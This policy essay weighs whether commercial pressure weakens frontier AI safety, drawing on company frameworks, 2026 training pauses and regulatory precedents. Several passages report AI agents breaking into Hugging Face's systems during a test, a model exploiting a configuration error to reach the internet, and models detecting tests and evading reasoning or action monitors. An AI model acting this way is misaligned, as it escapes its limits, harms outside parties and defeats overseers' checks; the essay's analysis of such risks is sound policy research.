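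OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its equivalent of Anthropic's policy, has contained a similar clause since April 2025. If another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements for the type of danger involved. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

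Both companies' clauses depend on marginal risk, the danger that one more model adds to the danger that already exists. If criminals can already use a rival's unprotected model to plan an attack, a company that blocks the same request on its own model may prevent little harm and lose customers.

This reasoning can go wrong when several companies follow it. Suppose the first unprotected model creates a 5% chance of a serious attack each year, and every further one adds half a percentage point. Four other developers could each decide that half a point is too little to matter. Together they would raise the yearly risk from 5% to 7% without any of them breaking its own policy. The problem is similar in Polborn's racing model, where the least careful developer sets the standard for everyone else.

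OpenAI's conditions require it to stay safer than the careless rival, which should limit how far its standards fall. They also require a public announcement, which would let outsiders object. However, OpenAI decides for itself whether the conditions are met.

### Scoring the companies

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied 16 companies that had made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, beginning in 2023. They turned the commitments into a list of things a company could show it had done, then searched for public evidence of each. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

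That is roughly what the racing models would predict, since good security is expensive and few customers can see it. But the researchers could score only what companies disclosed, and a company may have sound reasons for not disclosing how it guards its models. A secretive company with excellent security would also have scored badly.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers promised to publish safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve of the frameworks against 65 criteria, drawing on how other dangerous industries manage risk. Scores ran from 8% to 35%. The companies had published frameworks as promised, but these fell far short of what the researchers would expect from a mature safety programme. The grades cover only the written plans, so they don't measure whether companies follow them.

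The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, asks a panel of experts to grade developers in its *AI Safety Index*. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Five others, including Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, received a D or D-minus. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent catastrophic loss of control over future AI.

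None of these studies measures commercial pressure, so they can't show how much of the shortfall it caused. They do show large differences between companies in the same market, so competition doesn't force every developer down to the same level. The highest grades went to some of the most commercially successful developers. Safety may have helped their sales, as it can in Tsoy's model, or they may have had more money to spend on it.

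### When companies held back

If commercial pressure always won, no developer would delay a valuable model. Both Anthropic and OpenAI did so in 2026.

In April, Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the general public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It released a safer version in June, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Dianne Penn, a head of product at the company, told Axios that Anthropic was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release.

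OpenAI's restraint began with an accident in July, when its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, during a security evaluation. OpenAI then found early signs that Astra, a model it was developing, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. A model at that level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human help.

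On August 18, OpenAI confirmed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Meanwhile, it isolated its research computers more strictly from the internet and extended automated monitoring to more of its training and testing. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28 and delayed parts of Astra's release.

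By OpenAI's own measurements, its new model, Astra, behaved better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests designed to get around safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking exercises and left the surrounding computer systems looking vulnerable, to see whether they would attack those systems instead of doing the exercise. Sol, run without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

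Even so, OpenAI had to pause training again in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reported that training resumed on October 1 after an 11-day pause. It was the company's second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

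Both pauses came after something had gone wrong. They show that OpenAI will stop for a known failure, which is easier to justify to investors than stopping for a danger nobody has seen yet. The second pause also suggests that the first was not long or thorough enough to fix the underlying problem.

The timing of OpenAI's first pause is evidence against a simple account in which profit overrides safety. The company's investors were already unhappy when it announced the pause, according to Liu (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. OpenAI's revenue had grown by 18% between the first and second quarters, to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss had widened to $12.3 billion. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue exceeded $11.5 billion.

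Liu also reports that some people online doubted OpenAI's explanation, suspecting that it was marketing or wondering whether developers might start citing safety to excuse training runs that had gone badly. Outsiders can't easily tell whether such an explanation is sincere. The suspicion is less plausible in this case because OpenAI described specific security failures that made it look bad.

### What did restraint cost?

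OpenAI wrote that its new security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it didn't publish the total cost. Experts estimated that the computing power it used to investigate the Hugging Face break-in cost between $4 million and $15 million, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In the second quarter, OpenAI took in $15 million in revenue about every five hours.

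The continuing costs are probably larger. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers, though the figure varies widely by task. It also warned customers that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, and at first it gave only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities. Some buyers may have gone elsewhere because of these restrictions, but OpenAI has not reported how many.

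Neither company's sales appear to have suffered much. Anthropic's revenue rose by nearly half from the second quarter, when it was holding Mythos back, to the third. By late September, OpenAI's sales were running at nearly twice their second-quarter pace. These figures don't measure what either company would have earned without the delays, and both were selling other models throughout. A pause in training also has little effect on current sales. Altman said that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the August pause would affect later ones, so most of the commercial cost would come later.

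These delays were also short. Anthropic had a safer version of Mythos ready in about two months, and each of OpenAI's general pauses in training lasted two weeks or less. The delays show that a large developer can withstand weeks of delay for the sake of safety, but they are weak evidence of whether it would accept a year's delay while a rival moved ahead, the situation that Anthropic rewrote its policy to prepare for.

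### Do companies race to the top?

Anthropic has long argued that competition can improve safety, because when one company adopts a good practice, customers and the public come to expect it and rivals have to follow. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top". In a race to the bottom, by contrast, each company lowers its standards because the others may do so. When Anthropic revised its policy in 2026, it counted the race to the top among the original version's successes, and wrote that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months".

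The dates support part of this claim. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed with the first version of its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Meta and xAI did not publish theirs until February 2025, about 17 months after Anthropic.

Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted such frameworks, but Anthropic's example was not the only reason. METR had proposed the idea, and Anthropic acknowledged both METR's work and policy proposals from the UK, the EU and the US. Meta and xAI published theirs after the Seoul summit, where governments had asked developers for a public promise and set a deadline of early 2025. Anthropic's closest rivals may have copied it voluntarily, but governments probably had more influence on many of the rest.

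Seventeen months is also a long time in this industry. Anthropic points out that its models were essentially chat programs when it wrote its first policy. They now use computers, write and run software, and carry out long tasks on their own. A safety practice that takes well over a year to spread may be out of date by the time the last company adopts it.

Copying a document also takes much less effort than copying the safeguards it describes. Anthropic reports that some companies have built filters like its own against biological weapons, which is better evidence for its claim than the frameworks are. Yet the low scores Stelling and colleagues gave the frameworks suggest that most companies have adopted the form of a safety framework more readily than its substance.

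Companies may copy weaknesses too. Anthropic widened its escape clause in October 2024, and OpenAI introduced its own six months later. That order doesn't prove that OpenAI copied Anthropic, just as the order of the frameworks doesn't prove a race to the top. If Anthropic's example can raise standards, though, it can presumably also lower them. Mowshowitz asks why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic says it can't make, and Williams and Freund worry that rivals will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own policies without offering anything in return.

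Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy suggests how far the race to the top can go. If a competitor introduces a much better safeguard, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, provided that this would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor. Anthropic doesn't promise to delay a model in the meantime. Good filters could spread this way, because one company can build them at a reasonable cost and its rivals can see that they work. Security against the best government hackers is unlikely to spread this way, because Anthropic doubts that any company can achieve it alone.

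### Staff who doubt their own models

Axios reported in November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. In internal tests, both companies had found it hard to contain or control models far more powerful than the ones they sold. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

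This testimony comes from insiders and has the usual weaknesses, and Axios didn't report what share of the staff held these views. But the employees know far more than outsiders about the unreleased models, and many would lose money if their company slowed down.

Some staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That would protect the public from some kinds of misuse, but the company could still get much of the models' commercial value by using them to speed up its own research. A model could also still escape, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold models back.

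## Has safety regulation restrained commercial pressure in other industries?

AI developers have worked under few binding safety rules, so their record can't show how such rules would affect them. Factories, power plants, garages and aircraft makers have been subject to safety rules for decades, and economists have measured some of the effects. These measurements are the closest thing to a direct test of whether a rule can restrain a company that wants to save money.

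### Random inspections in California

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, inspected some randomly chosen workplaces in dangerous industries. Random selection makes the effect of inspections easier to measure, because inspectors often go where an accident has just happened, and injuries tend to fall after a bad year whether or not anyone visits.

*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected firms with 409 similar firms in the same industries and regions. It counted injuries from insurance claims rather than the firms' own logs, because inspections often lead firms to keep fuller logs, which makes them look more dangerous.

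Inspections reduced annual injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%, and the improvement lasted at least five years. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had disappeared, compared with 5.6% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The economists found no loss of jobs, pay or sales, though their estimate for sales was too rough to rule out a fall of about 8%.

Levine (2012) told Congress that each inspection saved employers and their insurers roughly $98,000 to $197,000. The figure depends on executives' guesses about the indirect costs of injuries. If it is roughly right, many employers may have been neglecting precautions that would have paid for themselves. That would make the study weaker evidence about commercial pressure than it seems, because it is easier for an inspector to point out an overlooked saving than to ask a company to give up profit.

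The true effect may also be smaller. The economists couldn't see the full list from which Cal/OSHA had drawn its random sample, so they chose the comparison firms themselves. A Department of Labor review therefore rated the evidence of cause and effect as "moderate". The same three economists later studied a federal programme that used a lottery to choose among 13,251 hazardous workplaces. The foundation Arnold Ventures, which supported the research, reports in its summary, *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, that being chosen reduced serious injuries by 3%, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance. This figure probably understates the effect of an inspection, because inspectors never reached a fifth of the chosen workplaces and visited about a quarter of those not chosen within three years. Neither study measures how many firms behave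 better simply because an inspector might come.

### Nuclear plants that had to make a profit

Before the late 1990s, most US nuclear reactors belonged to local monopolies, and state officials set electricity prices so that the owners recovered their costs. Many states then opened their electricity markets to competition, and about half of the country's commercial reactors passed to companies that sold power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that these companies would neglect safety for short-term profit.

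Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found that safety improved instead. She compared reactors that changed hands with those that didn't, before and after the transfers. In an earlier version, in her thesis *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics* (2013), she estimated reductions of 17% in unplanned shutdowns and power changes, 46% in fires, and 35% in serious enforcement actions by the federal regulator. The estimates are imprecise, but she could rule out even a moderate increase in these events. The improvement was larger after she accounted for the transferred reactors generating more electricity, which created more opportunities for accidents.

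The new owners had a strong financial reason to keep their reactors running. A nuclear plant costs a lot to build but little to run, so each day of lost output is expensive. A price-regulated utility could often pass this cost on to its customers, but a company selling at market prices had to bear it. Much of the maintenance that prevents a shutdown also prevents accidents.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal safety regulator, oversaw both groups of reactors and doesn't appear to have enforced its rules differently for the two. It stationed inspectors at plants and could order an unsafe plant to close. Owners couldn't hide an unplanned loss of output, because meters record the power that reaches the grid. Hausman's results show that a strong profit motive can coexist with good safety under a strict regulator, but not how much of the safety came from the regulator, because every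 reactor was regulated.

Hausman could not directly observe the risk of a catastrophe. Federal law limits what a nuclear plant's owner must pay for one, so a company that works hard to avoid expensive shutdowns might still spend too little on preventing a meltdown.

### When the customer chooses the tester

Cal/OSHA and the nuclear regulator employ their own inspectors, but many governments rely on private firms, which have a commercial reason to please the customers they inspect. In New York State, drivers get their cars' emissions tested at licensed garages. The state fixes the price, at about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't compete on price, but they can attract drivers by passing cars that should fail. A loyal customer's repairs may be worth thousands of dollars a year to a garage.

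*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. Each additional rival within a fifth of a mile raised the share of cars that passed by about 0.07 percentage points. Since only 7% of cars failed, this means each extra rival let through about one in every hundred cars that should have failed. Garages had good reason to be lenient, because drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to come back the next year.

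The researchers inferred cheating from patterns that honest testing would be unlikely to produce, rather than observing it directly. Some stations test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as a city's police cars, so they have no customers to lose. These stations were no more lenient when they had rivals nearby.

Competition also had more effect on cars from 2000 or earlier, whose tests were easier to fake. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes just before the test, but the car's computer then shows some of its self-checks as incomplete. New York allowed two incomplete checks on these older cars and only one on newer cars.

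Competition affected the results even though the state tried to stop cheating. In 2010, the state carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits and revoked or suspended 175 licences.

### What changed when polluters stopped hiring their auditors

Bennett and colleagues could only observe a conflict of interest. In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists removed one and measured what happened.

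Since 1996, Gujarat had required its more polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions three times a year and reported to the state regulator. Auditing teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its licence. Despite these safeguards, a plant could reportedly buy an audit for $200 to $300. This was often less than the measurements cost, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

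*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. Half of the plants in each region, chosen at random, came under new rules.

| | Ordinary audits | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Choice of auditor** | The plant chose. | The experiment assigned an auditor at random. |
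| **Payment** | The plant paid a price it had negotiated. | A central pool paid a fixed fee that covered the cost of proper measurements. |
| **Checks on the auditor** | Very few. | An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning. |
| **Reward for accuracy** | None. | In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more. |

To check the ordinary audits, the economists sent the same agency to a sample of the other plants, where 29% of audits had falsely reported pollution below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. The new rules reduced false reports by 80%, to about 6% of audits. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly at the plants that hadn't hired them. The reform therefore changed how auditors behaved, rather than only replacing bad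 auditors with good ones.

Average pollution from the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the usual variation between readings. The dirtiest plants improved most. In practice, the regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so these plants had the most to fear from an honest report.

Duflo and colleagues made all the changes together, so they can't measure each one's effect, although other evidence from the study suggests that paying for accuracy helped. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries. Pollution is unusually easy to check because a second inspector can return to the same pipe or chimney within weeks and repeat the measurement.

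### How the aviation regulator missed a danger in the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new airliner before it can carry passengers. The FAA has done this for decades, and it lets manufacturers' employees do part of the work on its behalf. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX showed how badly this arrangement can fail.

In 2010 Airbus announced a version of its A320 that burned less fuel. To compete, Boeing put larger engines on its existing 737, which was quicker than designing a new aircraft. The engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS to compensate, which could push the nose down without pilot input. After an 18-month investigation, a House committee listed production pressure among the five main causes of the plane's failures, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020).

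Boeing had considerable power to approve its own work. *Another Issue for MAX?* (2019), from the trade publication AirInsight, explains that the FAA had given Boeing more authority over safety assessments after a procedural change in 2009. AirInsight thought FAA engineers would probably have rejected some of these assessments if they had been in charge.

Boeing made MCAS more aggressive late in development and apparently never submitted the changes to the FAA, according to AirInsight's *Congress has created a costly international patchwork quilt* (2019). Boeing also expected pilots who didn't know about MCAS to handle a malfunction. The House committee concluded that the company had withheld crucial information about the software from the FAA, airlines and pilots, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*.

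The FAA certified the plane in March 2017. In October 2018, a Lion Air flight crashed 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The plane stayed in service, and in March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in a similar way, killing 157. Regulators around the world then grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months, according to NBC Bay Area.

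The Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General found in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA's guidance didn't deal adequately with new technology in an existing aircraft model. The FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The inspector general also doubted that the FAA could reliably spot the next serious problem at the Boeing unit that did certification work on the agency's behalf.

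Senate Commerce Committee investigators found that Boeing improperly influenced the FAA's testing of the 737 MAX even after two of the planes had crashed. The tests used a simulator to measure how quickly pilots reacted to a failure of MCAS, the flight-control software involved in both crashes, and were part of the FAA's review before it let the plane return to service.

The case shows that a regulator that can ground an aircraft may not do so in time if it depends on the manufacturer for its understanding of the danger. But one disaster can't show how often delegation fails, and the investigators judged these decisions knowing the outcome.

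### Do the same conditions hold for frontier AI?

The successful rules dealt with measurable harm. Injuries, reactor shutdowns and factory emissions all occur often enough to show whether a company is improving. Some AI accidents can be counted too, such as an AI agent breaking into another company's computers, but counting cannot show whether a company is getting better at preventing a catastrophe that has never happened.

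Regulators would have to rely on evaluations instead, but these can mislead if a product behaves differently during a test than in normal use. Volkswagen installed devices that could detect a laboratory emissions test and change how the car ran, according to Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat*. The research it describes also found that carmakers facing fiercer competition cheated more. Bengio and colleagues reported that AI models have become better at telling a test from real use, so a model could defeat a test even if its engineers were honest.

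Independent inspection is easier to arrange. Brundage (2026) writes that AI systems receive less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products or company accounts. Developers still largely choose which outside evaluators to let in, much as Gujarat's polluters chose their auditors. A government could instead assign evaluators and pay them from a common fund, which would require no scientific breakthrough.

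Finding enough competent evaluators would be harder. OpenAI published a proposal for federal rules in 2026, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the necessary measurement methods and assessor institutions mostly didn't exist yet. Lawfare adds that rigid government hiring and pay make it hard to attract and keep experts. A regulator without enough experts would probably have to rely on developers' staff, as the FAA relied on Boeing's.

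Penalties also have to be credible. The nuclear regulator could close a plant, and Gujarat's regulator could close a factory. No US agency has a comparable standing power over frontier models. However, the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, which shows that a government can interrupt a developer's sales.

The nuclear owners had a further incentive that AI developers mostly lack, because an unsafe event at a reactor often stopped the reactor from earning money. When OpenAI paused training after its agents broke into Hugging Face, it kept selling its existing models. A rule that suspended sales after a serious accident would give developers an incentive closer to that of reactor owners.

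Stable technology may be the hardest condition to meet, because a legislature can create independent inspectors and heavy penalties but can't stop the technology from changing. Reactors and factory machinery change slowly, so inspectors can learn what usually goes wrong. The FAA failed when Boeing added unfamiliar software to an existing plane, and AI developers add unfamiliar abilities with almost every new model. Lawfare argues that rules designed for OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, would have needed substantial revision for GPT-4, released in 2023.

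### The argument over an "FAA for AI"

In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the United States regulate frontier AI roughly as it regulates aircraft. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares AI models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if they are badly designed. He previously thought the risks were too unclear for strict rules, so he supported laws that only required developers to disclose their safety procedures and report incidents, but he now believes the risks are clear enough for stricter ones.

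Under his plan, a qualified third party would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tester could be a public agency or a private organisation authorised by the government. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three dangers. The government could block or reverse a release if the risk was unacceptable.

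Other company leaders prefer different models, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants a body like FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. The industry would fund it, the federal government would supervise it, and its reviews would be voluntary at first. Sam Altman of OpenAI wants a US-led international forum that would certify countries and companies.

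The evidence from New York and Gujarat suggests that who picks the tester may matter more than which agency the government copies. If developers can choose among several authorised testers, the testers will have the same reason to be lenient as New York's garages. A system in which a public body assigns each tester and checks its work will be more like Gujarat's reformed one. Industry funding need not corrupt the results in such a system, although the Gujarat experiment didn't test a body in which the industry had a say.

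David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, opposes requiring AI models to get approval. He calls it "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans wait to get a driving licence. He argues that models would wait in long queues, the United States would fall behind China, and Anthropic would benefit from rules that smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). He told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

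*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei renewed his appeal to Congress at the end of November and that it was coolly received outside Anthropic. Sacks objected that a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations was about a hundred times too low to single out the leading models and could burden smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Amodei had said in August that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow the largest developers and spare smaller ones.

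Kahn replies to Sacks that many industries thrive under safety rules. He cites a quip by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a San Francisco sandwich shop must follow more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic. The city still has more than 3,000 restaurants. Kahn accepts that large chains find the rules easier to follow, but thinks the public is much better off with food safety laws.

The California inspections support Amodei, since they did no detectable damage to the firms. But those firms could keep operating while they fixed their problems, whereas his plan could stop a product from going on sale. Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 and waited until 2017 for its certificate. AI developers release new models every few months, so even a three-month wait could use up much of a model's time at the frontier. An understaffed regulator could shorten the wait by letting developers certify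 more of their own work, but that would risk repeating the FAA's mistake.

Kahn's answer about China is less convincing. He points out that China already has stricter laws than the United States on labelling AI-generated content, but a labelling law doesn't delay a powerful model the way a safety test might. A rule that binds only American developers could still leave them racing against foreign ones.

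A commentary in Fortune (2026) proposes treating certification as a minimum and having independent assessors keep monitoring AI systems in use. This might shorten the wait before release, and it would give regulators another chance to catch what their tests missed. It would help most with dangers that come with a warning. The Lion Air crash was one such warning, and the FAA had more than four months to act on it before the second crash. Lawfare argues that if AI companies are right about the risks, some of the harm could be irreversible, so a regulator would have to step in before release.

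## Can a regulator set rules for a technology nobody fully understands?

A regulator can stop a dangerous model before release only if it can recognise one. Sceptics often object that nobody understands AI, which combines three separate difficulties. Developers know things about their models that regulators don't. Even developers don't fully understand the models. And what anyone learns about one model may not be true of the next.

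### What regulators don't know and what nobody knows

In September 2026, Anthropic admitted in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the world "can't see what's going on inside AI labs". It offered to publish some figures, including how much of its AI research is now done by AI.

Commercial pressure helps to keep some evidence about frontier AI hidden. In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit evaluator, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted details could help other developers move faster. A legislature could close this gap without new science by giving a regulator the right to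 see such evidence and a duty to keep it secret.

Full access wouldn't have settled the question, though. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR reports that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Training shapes a model's behaviour by adjusting an enormous set of numbers until the model's answers score well, and nobody can read those numbers well enough to predict what the model will do in every new situation. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, states in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended. Companies therefore can't give regulators a full understanding of their models, even if a law requires it.

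Knowledge about frontier AI also goes out of date faster than it used to. METR estimated that the capabilities of Anthropic's models had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). The estimate is rough, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If it is right, a safety study that takes one year now falls as far behind as a two-year study did before.

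### Acting early or waiting for evidence

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the timing problem now known as Collingridge's dilemma. People can change a technology easily while it is new, but they don't yet know what needs changing. By the time the harm is obvious, jobs, buildings and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is a British royal commission in the early days of the motor car, which considered dust from untarred roads the most serious problem.

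Frontier AI has quickly become harder to regulate. In 2020, few businesses relied on these models, so a government could have imposed conditions on developers with little disruption. By late 2026, Anthropic had promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars, and thousands of large customers were paying for its models. A rule that took a leading model off the market would now disrupt far more people, and more of them would resist it.

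Bengio and colleagues describe a closely related problem, the "evidence dilemma." AI systems change rapidly, while evidence about their dangers emerges slowly and is hard to assess, so governments must choose between acting on weak evidence and waiting.

In Collingridge's account, regulators who wait at least learn more about the technology. With AI, they may learn only about last year's model, as Anthropic found with the laboratory trial on biological risk that it supported. So a government that insists on firm evidence about current models may never get it.

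Collingridge advised favoring decisions that would be easy to correct if they proved wrong, rather than relying on better forecasting. For AI rules, this means asking how much damage a mistaken rule would do and how quickly it could be changed.

### Three kinds of rule

Some rules require much more knowledge from a regulator than others. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer distinguished three kinds in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). A rule can prescribe a measure, such as fitting a particular filter to a chimney. It can set a result, such as a maximum amount of smoke, and let the company decide how to meet it. Or it can require the company to study its own risks, write a plan for managing them and keep records. Under a rule of this last kind, American seafood processors must identify the points at which food could become unsafe and document how they control each one.

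| | Prescribe a measure | Set a result | Require a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI example** | Use a second AI model to read an agent's written reasoning and block dangerous actions. | Comply with no more than one in 10,000 forbidden requests. | Publish how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and follow that plan. |
| **What the regulator must know** | Which measure works on every model covered | How to measure the result reliably | Whether the plan is sensible and the company follows it |
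| **How the rule fails** | The measure stops working, but companies still have to use it. | A model passes the test and misbehaves in use. | The plan is weak, or it exists only on paper. |

A regulator can easily check whether a company has taken a prescribed measure, but the measure may stop working. For example, many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers commonly have a second model read this text and stop the first one if it seems to be planning something harmful. AISI reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without written reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to.

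Monitors that see only a model's actions are not an adequate substitute for monitoring its written reasoning. When testers told models to escape from weak simulated environments, recent models evaded an action-only monitor more often than earlier ones had. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind these findings, also reports that some of the properties monitors depend on are weakening faster than the institute expected in May. A law requiring developers to monitor written reasoning would have been sensible when it passed, but it could protect people less each year even if companies fully complied.

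A rule that sets a required result avoids this problem, because a company can change its methods whenever it likes. But the regulator then has to measure the result, which is hard when failures are rare. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 uses. A tester who tries it 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. The number of trials rises in proportion as the target rate falls, so a rate of one in a million requires about 3 million. The calculation is valid only if the trials resemble real use and the model doesn't behave better when it detects a test.

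A regulator has the least to do at the outset when it requires companies to write a plan. Coglianese and Lazer thought this approach suited industries where results are hard to measure and companies differ too much for one prescribed method to suit them all. Frontier AI fits that description fairly well, and California's 2025 law, SB 53, mainly takes this approach. According to a California Assembly analysis, the law sets no particular standards but requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

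A company could satisfy such a law with a thin plan. Stelling and colleagues gave low grades to twelve developers' safety frameworks, which suggests that many would. A plan also can't cover a danger that the company has overlooked. OpenAI followed its release process for GPT-4o, but the process contained no test for flattery. To do more than collect these plans, a regulator needs experts who can judge their quality.

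### Counting computation

Every rule also has to specify which models it covers. Several laws use a compute threshold, meaning that a legal duty applies when training a model takes more than a set number of arithmetic operations, such as multiplications. Developers can estimate this number before training starts, and models trained with more computation have generally been more capable. A legislature can therefore choose which models to cover without defining what makes a model dangerous.

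California's law and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold at 10²⁶ computing operations, while the European Union's AI Act sets it at 10²⁵, a tenth as much. California's strictest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the National Law Review.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 4, 2026), Jared Kaplan of Anthropic wrote that most Claude models released that year used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that had advanced the frontier. This undermines the higher threshold, which would miss those models.

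How a law counts matters here, because a developer trains a model in stages.

| | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| **Threshold** | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations |
| **What counts** | The original training, plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | Everything meant to improve the model before release, including the generation of artificial training data |
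| **Models below the line** | Not covered | The European Commission can still designate a model as posing systemic risk |
| **Who can move the line** | The legislature | The Commission |

Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, according to a clarification reported in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. Most of the year's Claude models therefore fall below California's threshold even on its broad count, and presumably below New York's too.

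California law requires developers to publish a report when they release a frontier model, but Anthropic would not have to publish one for any of these models. The law still covers the company if it has trained even one model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Vladimir Nesov, who replied to backslashN, thinks its largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably exceed that threshold. But the law would not cover a developer that kept every model below the threshold, however capable its models were and however much it earned.

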